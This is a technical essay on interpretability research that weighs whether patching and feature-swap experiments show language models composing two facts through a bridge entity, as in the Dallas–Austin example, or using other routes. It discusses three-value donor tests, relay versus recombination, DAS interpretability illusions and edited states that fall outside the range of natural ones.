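The argument assumes that the edited "California" features represent the bridge entity and don't already carry the answer, "Sacramento". The model also had to produce "Sacramento" in the Oakland run, so features taken from that run might already carry it. The edit would then only pass the answer along. Lindsey and colleagues avoided features with an obvious link to the answer, but they labeled features largely by reading the texts on which each one is active, and such labels can be wrong. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first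 thought a feature represented a sum ending in 5, when it actually detected that a 6 and a 9 were about to be added. They had mistaken the inputs to a step for its result, and a very similar mistake about the "California" features would make the premise false. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, an outside test of the method on a small model, reports a related mismatch. One feature's example texts suggested that it picked out the later of several years, but it promoted large numbers whatever year the prompt contained.

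Another difficulty is that each feature in the dictionary used for the Dallas experiment can write to its own layer and every later one, so a single feature can absorb a chain of steps. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers in a simpler dictionary but not in the cross-layer version. A "Texas" feature might likewise include a push towards "Austin" that the original model computes separately. One check would be to make the same edit and ask for the state's bird or year of admission, since a feature that carried only "Sacramento" would not help the model answer either question. The three-value test is more direct, because its patch should produce different answers depending on whether the model relays or recombines.

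The argument assumes that later layers use the inserted state as California. Even if that state means California and nothing more, those layers may not look up California's capital. A model with separate cues would also answer "Sacramento" and give the same results for all five swaps in the table. The graph looks a little like this, with Texas and "say a capital" each adding support for Austin. Inhibiting either branch lowered the "say Austin" features, which might mean that they need both. But the researchers pushed each branch well below zero, which could also silence features that merely add up their inputs. A restricted lookup table would pass the same swaps too if it had an entry for each inserted place. The experiment therefore supports the loose reading of this premise, that later layers respond to information about California, much better than the strict one, that they retrieve the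 same stored fact that answers "What is the capital of California?"

**A reachable state.** Taken literally, this premise is false of the Dallas experiment. Dictionary features are never below zero in an ordinary run, yet the edit set the Texas features to negative values. It combined them with California features at twice their strength and fully active Dallas features, while the attention weights were kept from the original question. But the premise only has to hold approximately, meaning that the later layers process the edited state roughly as they would a natural one about California. They might not if the edit were so strong that the rest of the hidden state had little effect and the model named a city associated with the inserted place. This is a more serious worry for Beijing and Constantinople, at 8×, than for Sacramento and Atlanta. Ameisen and colleagues also say that they typically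 try an edit at several layers and report the one with the largest effect, which favours strong responses over typical ones.

An edit could activate a pathway that the network doesn't use in the unedited run. For example, a network could answer the Dallas question by direct lookup and still have a working connection from states to capitals. The best evidence against this possibility is that Lindsey and colleagues traced the unedited run and found that the Texas features contributed to "Austin". But they traced it in the replacement model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in a replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The graph also contains the shortcut from Dallas, so even a perfect tracing would show two causes of the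 unedited answer.

The sample is small and isn't neutral between the rival explanations. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method does badly on obscure entities, because the dictionary has often learned no features for them. It works best on places like Texas and California, which appear very often in training text. A restricted table is also most likely to have entries for these places, so success on them is weak evidence about combinations absent from training. Gurnee and colleagues ran a larger trial with randomly chosen replacements, which partly answers the objection that the examples were selected, but not the worry about familiar facts. The results of Yang and colleagues vary widely between types of question, which is another reason not to extrapolate from capitals.

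### What direct lookup fails to predict

Clean edits still count as evidence, even though the argument from them can fail in many ways. The argument is strongest as a comparison of two hypotheses, composition and pure direct lookup, and pure direct lookup predicts the results of clean edits poorly.

If a model used direct lookup and had no internal state for Texas that affected the answer, researchers looking for such a state should find nothing useful. If they inserted something labelled "California" anyway, the edit might have no effect, make the model less confident in Austin, or produce nonsense. The lookup hypothesis gives no reason to expect the model to answer "Sacramento", or to switch to Atlanta for Georgia and Victoria for British Columbia.

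Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much this counts:

$$\frac{P(\text{bridge used} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{pure lookup} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{bridge used})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{pure lookup})} \times \frac{P(\text{bridge used})}{P(\text{pure lookup})}.$$

Suppose a model that uses the bridge entity gives the predicted capital after 60% of swaps, roughly the rate in the larger trial. Suppose also that a pure lookup model, when edited, names one of the 50 state capitals at random, an assumption that favors the lookup hypothesis. A single success is then 0.6 / 0.02 = 30 times as likely if the model uses the bridge entity as it is if the model only looks up answers. Each further success multiplies this ratio by less than 30, because the swaps may share a flaw. If the inserted features carry the donor's answer, every swap will succeed for that reason,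 and a hundred successes will be no better than a few at ruling out this explanation.

The Constantinople result is especially hard to explain as pure lookup. The training text is very unlikely to have ever paired Dallas with the capital of the Byzantine Empire, so the model can hardly have stored that answer for that question. The mechanism that produced the answer responded to the inserted content even though the prompt still named Dallas. The large edit makes the result less natural, but doesn't explain why the model named the right city.

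Someone who still favours direct lookup therefore has to make a further assumption, for example that the inserted features already contain the answer, or that the edit switched on a second route through the network. Neither assumption is far-fetched for a single example like Dallas, but further experiments can test both.

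## Whether the edited state carries the intermediate answer or the final one

An ordinary patch can't test either of the first two premises: that the edited state holds the bridge entity rather than the answer, and that later layers use the state as that entity.

Suppose the recipient question is "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the donor question is the same but with Oakland, and the patched model answers "Sacramento". The later layers may have looked up California's capital, or they may have passed along an answer already computed in the Oakland run. Both would produce the same output, so repeating the experiment with many more cities wouldn't distinguish them.

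### A donor that asks a different question

What does help is changing the donor's question. Write the recipient's question as $g(f(x))$, as before, and the donor's as $h(f(x'))$, where $x'$ is Oakland and $h$ is some other fact about states. After the patch, the answer depends on what the later layers do with the copied state:

$$\text{ignore it: } g(f(x)) \qquad \text{relay it: } h(f(x')) \qquad \text{recombine it: } g(f(x')).$$

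In an ordinary patch, $h$ and $g$ are the same relation, so the relayed and recombined answers are identical. If the donor uses the largest-city relation instead, all three answers differ.

| Donor question | Ignored | Relayed | Recombined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Oakland | Austin | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Largest city of the state containing Oakland | Austin | Los Angeles | Sacramento |

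Researchers have to choose donors carefully for this three-value test. Savannah would not work as a donor here, because Atlanta is both the capital and the largest city of Georgia.

"Sacramento" would now be good evidence against relay, since it isn't the right answer to either question. "Los Angeles" is harder to interpret, because the copied state might hold both "California" and "largest city" before the lookup has happened. The later layers would then do the second hop and still produce the answer that relay predicts.

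The answer "Sacramento" also has another possible explanation. Processing "Oakland" might retrieve many facts about California, including its capital, and the later layers would then only have to select the one that fits "capital". The model would still have identified California on the way to its answer, but it would have retrieved the capital before the patched site rather than after it.

### How much a careful edit already rules out

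The swap from Texas to California was more selective than an ordinary patch. Lindsey and colleagues inserted only the "California" features from the Oakland prompt and left out a separate group labeled "say Sacramento". This excludes the final answer only if the labels are right, and Lindsey and colleagues call them "very rough interpretations".

Changing the donor's question would help less with a feature swap than with a patch, because a feature adds the same vector, up to scale, whichever prompt it came from. For a swap, changing the recipient's question is better, for example by asking for the state's bird.

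*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar edit in models that take both images and text. One question showed a Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains the country's capital. Replacing components related to Canada with ones related to Greece changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The method excluded the tokens of the final answer from the components it selected, so the edit is unlikely to have simply passed the final answer along. The same kind of edit failed on a question about the code of an airport serving the capital, and editing both the capital and the country gave better control than editing the country alone.

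Another option is a donor prompt that contains no question. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, show why this is attractive. They patched intermediate entities in chains of up to ten facts, using donors with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations. The final answers changed as predicted, but relay predicts those answers too. The patches also changed the entities further along the chain, within one more pass through the model's layers, which is evidence against relay.

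Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, avoided the problem by taking the donor state from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan". A typical recipient question asked for the head of state of the country where some person is a citizen. Shi replaced the hidden state at the end of the phrase describing the country with the donor state. On 213 such questions, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave the answer for the inserted entity 57% to 68% of the time. They answered only 43% to 51% of the original questions correctly, when they had to identify the country themselves. The donor state had no final answer to carry, because the neutral sentence contained no question. It could still have carried a bundle of facts about Japan, so the experiment doesn't rule out that explanation.

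### Pointers and finished answers

Researchers first used patches with several distinct predicted outcomes to study how models find information in a text. In *Look Before You Leap* (2025), Variengien and Winsor gave 18 open models a range of retrieval tasks, such as reading a story and answering a question about it. Suppose the recipient question asks for the name of a character in one story, and the donor question asks for the city in another. A patch at the last position can leave the name unchanged, produce the city in the donor story, or produce a hybrid answer, the city in the recipient's story. Patches in early layers left the original answer unchanged, those in middle layers produced the hybrid, and those in late layers produced the donor answer. In the middle layers, the state seems to hold what the question asks for, and the late layers fetch the answer from the text.

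*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports the same change within a single position of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In each story, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to answer what one of them believes a container holds. In one pair, the recipient story mentions beer and then coffee, and its answer is coffee. The donor's answer is tea, the first drink in its story. A patch at any layer from 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. After layer 56, the same patch gave "tea". The state first held something like "the drink mentioned first", which later layers looked up in the recipient's story, and a few layers later it held the drink itself. The pattern was consistent across 80 pairs. A verdict of relay or recombination therefore applies only to the site tested, and may be wrong a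 few layers away.

Distinct predictions can separate only the explanations that researchers think to include. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea". They chose donors for which three accounts of how the model finds the answer predicted three different words. On one of these accounts, the hidden state contains a pointer to a particular word in the text. But the word this account predicted was also the donor's answer, so the result would have been the same if the hidden state had simply carried that answer.

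They noticed this and ran another patch on a small Gemma model, using a donor whose answer was "cod", a word absent from the recipient's text. Patching at the layer they had been studying didn't make the model output "cod", but patching one layer later did. So the earlier state held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the recipient's text, and the later state held the answer.

### Two models that only the three-value test tells apart

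*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) turned this kind of patch into a fixed procedure and tested it on networks whose computation was already known. The motivation came from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when many processes can use it. The presence of a channel that broadcasts information to all parts of a network doesn't show whether those parts compute with the information or just forward it.

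Each input to their main model describes a small world of four objects, four people and four places. Some records give the holder of each object ("The holder of football is Jeff"), and others give each person's place ("Jeff is in the room"). To answer "Where is the football?", the model needs one record of each kind, and the holder is the bridge entity.

The model has 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One reads only the holder records, one reads only the location records, and two have no memory. The modules exchange messages through a shared broadcast over four rounds for each token of the answer. On the football question, the location module produces the answer, and it can learn about the holder only through the broadcast. He and Wu trained the model on final answers alone, so training did not specify what the messages should contain.

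In one of their examples, the recipient world has Jeff in the room holding the football and Bill in the hospital. In the donor world, Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu replaced the holder module's message with the one it wrote in the donor world. If the location module ignores the message, the answer is still "room". If the message contains the donor's answer, the answer is "kitchen". If the message identifies Bill and the location module looks him up in its own records, the answer is "hospital".

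This version rules out both alternative explanations in the Dallas example, because the question stays the same and only the facts change. The edit can't introduce a different relation, and no set of facts about Bill from the donor world could include "hospital".

He and Wu built two kinds of small reference network to calibrate the test, and trained two of each. In the relay networks, the part that produced the answer received only the incoming message, so the sender had to compute the answer. In the recombination networks, the sender passed on information about the person, and the receiver looked that person up. All four networks answered every question correctly and did badly when He and Wu cut the channel. The transplanted message produced the relayed answer in all 1,024 cases for each relay network and the recombined answer in all 1,024 for each recombination network.

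In the four main models, the transplant produced the recombined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without it. Only 1.0% of the outputs were the donor's correct answer. Because a model can get the donor question wrong, He and Wu also compared the outputs with the model's own answers in the donor world. In the 1,994 cases where this comparison could distinguish relay, the transplant copied the donor's output 12 times. Without further training, the transplant still produced the recombined answer in 95% of cases in worlds with twice as many objects, people and places.

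The 97.2% isn't very surprising on its own, because the holder module had no direct access to the location records and so could not easily work out the donor's answer. Another pair of models is more informative. In both, the holder module could also read the location records, so either module could do the second lookup. The two models started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same examples in the same order, except that for one model, He and Wu scrambled the places in the location module's records on every two-hop training example. They left the holder module's copy and the correct answer unchanged, so only the holder module could learn to find the answer. He and Wu tested both models with correct records.

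| Result, out of 512 | Trained with scrambled records | Trained with intact records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 511 | 512 |
| Correct answers with the broadcast cut | 45 | 121 |
| Ordinary patch gives the donor's answer | 512 | 512 |
| Three-value patch gives the relayed answer | 511 | 0 |
| Three-value patch gives the recombined answer | 0 | 512 |

One model relays and the other recombines, even though both answer almost every question, both fail without the broadcast, and an ordinary patch changes every answer to the donor's in both. He and Wu ran the ordinary patch on a separate set of 512 questions. They confirmed the difference between the models by changing one module's records at test time and counting how often the answer followed the change. In the relay model, the answer followed the holder module's copy of the locations in 1,168 of 1,171 trials. In the recombining model,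 it followed the location module's records in all 1,171.

The relay model still combines two facts, but it does so before sending the message. Its holder module reads who has the football and then where that person is.

The test can also show that a message has no effect. He and Wu trained two models in which a single module read all the records, and replacing the broadcast with a donor's changed none of the 2,048 answers. Half of the questions needed two facts, and the models answered all of these correctly because the single module did both lookups.

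When He and Wu scrambled the location module's records in only a quarter of the two-hop training examples, all four models trained this way mostly relayed, in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. With intact records, models whose holder module could have computed the answer recombined about 97% of the time. Whether a model relayed or recombined depended on the training data and cannot be inferred from the architecture. Language models learn from far messier text, so it would be unwise to assume that a given site in one of them recombines.

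### Restoring and installing memory queries

A recombined answer shows that the message affects what the location module does, but not how. He and Wu suspected that the message changes which record the module retrieves. The module retrieves a record by computing a query, a vector that it compares with a key for each record. The donor's message might turn a query for Jeff's record into one for Bill's, or it might change the answer by altering the module's internal state directly.

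Two interventions tested this. **Restoring** the queries meant leaving the donor's message in place but putting back the queries from the unedited run. If the message works through retrieval, the original answer should return. **Installing** the queries meant keeping the original message and inserting only the queries that the donor's message had produced. If retrieval alone is enough, this should give the same answer as the full transplant.

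| Message | Queries | Recombined answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.4% |
| Donor's | Changed by the donor's message | 97.2% |
| Donor's | Original (restored) | 0.4% |
| Original | Changed by the donor's message (installed) | 97.2% |

Restoring the queries brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, and installing them reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047. Both tests are necessary because, if the answer changed only when the message and the queries changed together, restoring the queries would undo the effect, but installing them alone would not reproduce it.

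Random changes of the same size to the queries left 93% to 97% of the transplant's effect intact, so the result doesn't come from just any disturbance to the queries. He and Wu also installed queries from another donor world, where a third person, Cara, held the football. This produced Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without the change. The queries therefore specify whom to look up. In the relay model from the earlier pair, restoring the queries brought back none of the original answers, as one would expect if the message already contained the place.

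This comes closer to demonstrating the second hop than anything in the Texas experiment, because it shows the bridge entity selecting a record and that record supplying the answer.

### What happens in a pretrained model

He and Wu got a weaker result with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model. The model first answered a question about ownership with a name. The next message contained a register of names and locker codes and asked for the code of the person the model had named. He and Wu replaced the hidden state of the name at layer 4 with one from a donor conversation. Recombined answers, which pair the donor's owner with the recipient's register, rose from 12 to 71 of 128. Another 11 outputs matched the donor's code, up from 5.

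The patch left 56 answers unchanged. One likely reason is that the model had other ways to get the name. When He and Wu replaced the information that attention reads from the name with an average at every layer, the model still got 69 of 128 answers right, compared with 100 normally. Where the patch did change the answer, it did so through attention. Restoring and installing the attention weights in layers 20 to 27 both worked in 70 of 72 cases, while random changes of the same size passed both tests in only 2.

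The experiment shows that the procedure can work in an ordinary transformer, but it provides little evidence about the Dallas example. The model had already written the bridge entity as text, so it didn't have to reason latently, and the register contained the second fact.

### What can still pass the test

The test is hard to apply to questions like the one about Dallas, mainly because the facts are in the model's weights. He and Wu could place Bill in the kitchen in one world and in the hospital in another. Researchers can't give California different capitals in the donor and recipient runs without changing the weights or supplying new facts in the prompt. They can change the donor's question instead, but that brings back the bundle loophole.

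A model that relies on separate cues would also pass this test, because "California" and "capital" together still point to Sacramento when the donor prompt asks for the largest city. To rule this out, researchers would need crossed facts like those about Ann's and Bea's teachers and doctors.

The test also cannot distinguish shared facts from a restricted table that has an entry for California's capital. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* gives a reason to take the restricted table seriously. In its experiment, researchers patched bridge entities from single-fact questions into a small transformer. To guard against a ready-made answer, they also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer. The patches worked, but the model still failed on two-hop questions whose second fact it had learned only as a single fact.

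## Whether the edited route is the one the model normally uses

A recombined answer shows that a network can use an inserted bridge entity, but not that it was using one before the edit. The edit may have activated a connection from states to capitals that the network doesn't normally use. To rule this out, researchers need evidence about unedited runs, and they need to know whether the edited activations resemble those a real input would produce.

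### Tasks with and without a visible intermediate

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate values in unedited runs on 18 two-step tasks. Each prompt gave ten input-output examples and a new input, and the model had to infer the task from the examples. One task was to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, where the correct steps go from "bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico". Another was to give the birth year of a film's director, where they go from *Cape Fear* to Martin Scorsese to 1942.

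Their main model was the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3. They kept only the examples on which it got both steps and the whole task right, and dropped six tasks that had too few examples left. They applied the logit lens at each layer and recorded the reciprocal rank of the intermediate value, which is 1 if that value ranks first among the tokens, 1/2 if it ranks second and 1/10 if it ranks tenth. Each example's score was its highest reciprocal rank at any layer.

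In nearly every antonym example, the English antonym showed up clearly before the Spanish word did. The director showed up before the birth year in almost none of the film examples, although the model answered correctly. Across all tasks, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Some tasks, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, were mixed. A successful edit on one task is therefore weak evidence about the route a model takes on another, even if both have the form $g(f(x))$.

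The tasks without a visible intermediate tended to have a simple geometry. Let $e_x$ be the vector with which the model represents the input before the first layer, and $u_y$ the row of the unembedding matrix for the first token of the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested how well a single fixed shift $t$ links the two across a whole task:

$$u_{g(f(x))} \approx e_x + t.$$

They fitted $t$ on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the shift worked, the weaker the intermediate tended to be, with an $r^2$ of 0.65 across tasks in the main model and about the same in four others. One explanation is that models go directly from input to answer when training has produced such a shortcut, and otherwise work in steps. But the main comparison covers only 12 tasks, and $r^2$ fell to 0.30 with a different method of reading the hidden states.

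Failing to detect an intermediate value also doesn't prove that it is absent, because the logit lens can miss it. Khandelwal and Pavlick searched for only the first token of each intermediate value. That is a fair test for a word like "authentic" but a poor one for "Martin Scorsese", whose first token may be just "Martin". Their second reading method gave broadly similar results, but it also looks for tokens, and they acknowledge that current methods decode only some of what a model represents.

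It would also be a mistake to assume that the model uses every visible intermediate, since intermediates were often visible when the model got the whole task wrong. To check that they mattered, Khandelwal and Pavlick ran what amounts to a three-value test. The recipient prompt asked for a word's antonym in Spanish, and the donor prompt asked for a different word's antonym in German. In examples with a visible antonym, the patch lowered the original Spanish answer's score by 0.95 on average. It raised the score of the recombined answer, the Spanish for the donor's antonym, by 0.20, and that of the relayed German answer by 0.24. The later layers evidently could use the inserted antonym, but the patched state also carried either the German answer or a signal to translate into German. The effects were smaller on two tasks about companies, though larger where the company was visible than where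 it wasn't.

The study also measured the "compositionality gap", the share of examples on which a model fails the whole task despite getting every step right separately. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. These models can often get from the bridge entity to the answer when the prompt supplies the entity, but not when they have to find it themselves. Some of the gap probably comes from the unusual prompts, because the gap shrank faster with model size when the prompt spelled out the steps, as in "Add 100, multiply by 2."

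### More than one route at once

In a two-step computation, the model is usually thought to finish the first hop in earlier layers and the second in later ones. *Layer-Order Inversion* questions this order for longer chains. It used Biran and colleagues' decoding method to find the earliest layer at which each entity became readable in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. On two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge entity became readable at the head entity's position around layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the end of the question around layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at the end of the question around layer 4.2, before even the first bridge entity, which became readable around layer 5.6.

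The paper proposes that early layers recall many associated facts, including some from later hops, and that attention in deeper layers selects the relevant ones. In GPT-J, damaging early-layer states near the end of the question lowered the probability of the right answer more than damaging those at the head entity, especially on longer chains. In Llama 3, the stronger model, damage near the end had much less effect than damage at the head entity. Readings from early layers are also noisy, as the paper acknowledges. A question that ends by asking for a continent has only a few possible answers, so the right one might be readable early because it is a good guess.

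These results make it likely that a final answer gets support from several sources, only some of which pass through the bridge entity. They don't refute the two-step account of the Dallas question, since the paper found no inversion on two-hop questions.

There is good evidence that several parts of a model contribute separately to an answer, even when it recalls a single fact. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. They measured how much each attention head, one of the units that move information between positions, directly raised or lowered each possible answer. Some heads attended to "Colosseum" and promoted associated answers such as Italy and Rome. Others attended to "country" and promoted countries in general, largely regardless of the subject. A third group did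 both, and the MLPs also promoted answers of the right type. Often no single component was enough to make Italy the model's answer, but their combined effect was.

This closely resembles the separate-cues computation. The subject heads also promoted wrong attributes, as that computation predicts. For example, a head that promotes a person's sport still promoted "basketball" when the prompt was about Michael Jordan's country. The match isn't exact, because some information about the subject had already reached the relation's position, so parts of the network responded to the subject and relation together. Preliminary results also suggested that the relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Still, the results make separate cues a realistic explanation of the swap to California.

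The bridge entity can also compete with the answer. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, gave Llama 2 7B prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold and the bridge entity is Maria. They chose 568 questions about people on which the model gave one of three answers: the right person (52.3%), the bridge entity (42.4%) or the head entity's own spouse, Constanze in this example (5.3%). By the later layers, the hidden state at "mother" already promotes "Maria", exactly as it would if the prompt ended there. When attention in one of the last layers copies this state to the end of the question, the copied state promotes "Maria" more than "Leopold".

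An edit to the bridge entity can therefore change the output both by giving the second lookup a different input and by removing a rival answer. How much each effect contributes may also depend on wording. In "the spouse of Mozart's mother", the model reads "spouse" before "Mozart", so the information becomes available in a different order.

### An edit that makes its own route

The routes discussed so far all operate in unedited runs. An edit can also produce the predicted answer through a route that was inactive.

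Suppose the edited site holds two numbers, $h = (a, b)$. The first records the state, with $a = 1$ for Texas and $a = -1$ for California, but the later layers ignore it. The second affects the answer but is 0 on every real input. The model actually gets its answer by direct lookup, which bypasses the site and contributes $c = 1$ for Dallas and $c = -1$ for Oakland. The score for Austin over Sacramento is

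$$s = c + 2b,$$

and the model says "Austin" when $s$ is positive and "Sacramento" when it is negative. The natural states at the site are $(1, 0)$ for Dallas and $(-1, 0)$ for Oakland.

Suppose we patch from Oakland into Dallas along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and leave the perpendicular component unchanged. The difference between the two natural states is $(-2, 0)$. Its component along $v$ is $(-1, -1)$, so the edited state is $(1, 0) + (-1, -1) = (0, -1)$.

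| Part of the Dallas state replaced | Edited state | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 | Austin |
| First number | (−1, 0) | 1 | Austin |
| Second number | (1, 0) | 1 | Austin |
| Both numbers | (−1, 0) | 1 | Austin |
| Component along the diagonal | (0, −1) | −1 | Sacramento |

The diagonal edit gives exactly the same score as a real Oakland run, even though nothing at this site normally influences the answer to either question. The edit works because $v$ combines a direction that differs between Texas and California with another that can change the output, and neither direction has both properties.

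This is a version of a toy network by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They call the ignored direction "causally disconnected" and the normally inactive one "dormant", and describe the result as an interpretability illusion. The danger is greatest when researchers search for the direction automatically. In distributed alignment search (DAS), a program adjusts a direction until patches along it produce the outputs that a hypothesis predicts. The search rewards any direction that gives the right output, whatever route the effect takes. (Searches that allow arbitrary nonlinear alignment maps face a worse problem, since under some assumptions they can fit any algorithm to a network.)

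Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences that stop just before naming the person who receives something. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and John hands over some milk. The model correctly continues with "Mary", using information about which name came first. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for this information in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means that the preference disappeared on average.

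| Patch | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction without its ignored part | 14% | 128% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, the learned direction seems to carry the information, but most of its effect depends on a component that the next matrix discards, and replacing the whole state slightly strengthens the right answer. In GPT-2 Small, that matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect.

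They got a similar result for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of that direction.

### The dispute about the illusion

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by several of the researchers who developed DAS, objects to the test that removes the ignored part of a direction. In the original toy network, the hidden state for input $x$ is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. Everyone agrees that $h_3$, which carries the signal, is the faithful direction, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5. But the direction for $h_3$ also has an ignored part. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this remainder gives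 an output of only 1.8, so the faithful direction would count as an illusion under the proposed test.

The figure is 1.8 only if the remainder is left at its reduced length. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives 5, but so does rescaling the remainder of the illusory direction, so the test can't separate the two in this network with or without rescaling. The test does work in the two-number example above, where the real route bypasses the edited site. GPT-2 is closer to that example, because information can travel along its residual stream without passing through the MLP.

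Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. Patching along the learned MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with about 70% in the residual stream, and they interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues' measure would count a drop from 50.5% to 50.25% in the probability of the right name as a reduction of about 50% in the model's preference, even if no answer changed. They had defended the measure on the grounds that several components often contribute to one answer, and three with an effect of that size would reliably change it. On factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts, so it may do nothing more than return the donor's answer.

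Wu and colleagues' deeper objection is to the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and say that substantiated examples would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure. That is reasonable if the question is what a network could do, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the network answered the unedited question. The two sides are close on that point, since Wu and colleagues themselves conclude that the MLP states carry hardly any information about name order.

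*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) addresses this dispute by comparing learned edits with patches of the whole state at the same site. The paper reports that whole-state patching leaves the dormant part of Makelov's direction unchanged, so the edit has an effect that the network does not produce itself. But it also reports that the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful, has a larger effect than replacing the whole state (141% against 124%). A discrepancy between the two patches is therefore a reason for suspicion, but how strong a reason depends on its size. A learned direction that moves the output by 47% when replacing the whole state moves it by −8% is highly suspect.

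The swap from Texas to California is less likely than a DAS patch to activate a dormant route, because Lindsey and colleagues took their features from a dictionary instead of searching for whatever would produce "Sacramento". However, their edits pushed the model well beyond its usual range, which can also activate a dormant route.

### Edited states outside the normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an edit creates a state that no real input would produce. Suppose the natural states for some concept fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. An edit that combines the first coordinate of the natural state $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of the natural state $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Enough patches will produce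 a state outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured three kinds of real edits, including DAS patches and reconstructions from a feature dictionary. In all three, the edited states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other.

Such a departure is often harmless. If a change $\delta$ lies in a direction that the next matrix $W$ discards, then $W(h + \delta) = Wh$ and the change has no effect downstream. If the later layers use only the sign of some quantity, an unusual value with the right sign does no damage either. Whether a departure matters also depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't affect the final output could still mislead a researcher about what happens in the layers between.

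In the harmful cases, the edit reaches the right answer by activating a unit that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give a small example with two classes:

- class A: $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$
- class B: $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$

A network outputs "A" if any of three hidden units is active. Two of them respond to natural A states. The third is active only when $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ is positive, which is never true of the natural states.

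A common way to turn a B state into an A state is to add the difference between the class averages, here $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first B state gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The two normal units stay inactive, but the third computes $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$, and the network answers "A". Adding the same vector to the second B state gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$, and one of the normal units produces the answer. The edit succeeds both times, but a success rate of 100% would not show that half the successes used a route that no real input uses.

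Such an edit may also seem to have no side effects until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the edited state gives "A" in one range of contexts and an unrelated class "C" in another, even though the context alone would not have produced "C". Researchers who check that an edit leaves other outputs unchanged can catch this only in the contexts they try.

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to train the alignment map, the rule that picks out which part of a state to replace, with a second objective. The map still has to produce the predicted outputs, but it is also penalised when the edited state strays from a natural target. For a patch that should represent California in a question about capitals, the target would be the average of the states from real questions about the capital of California. The combined loss is

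$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \epsilon L_{\text{natural}},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the penalty. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty brought edited states closer to natural ones without lowering the success rate. On a synthetic task, a version that used only the natural targets cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with success rates above 99% both before and after. Maps that produced more natural states also tended to work better on classes they had not been trained on.

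This is encouraging but limited. Grant and colleagues say that staying close to natural states reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating a hidden route, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. The averages also depend on researchers correctly labelling which natural states share the same value.

### Checking the normal route

The most direct check is to disable the proposed route in an unedited run. In the two-number example, setting the whole site to its average over real inputs leaves $s = 1$, and the model still outputs "Austin". This shows that the route is dormant, however well the diagonal edit works. If the answer's score falls instead, the site was contributing to it.

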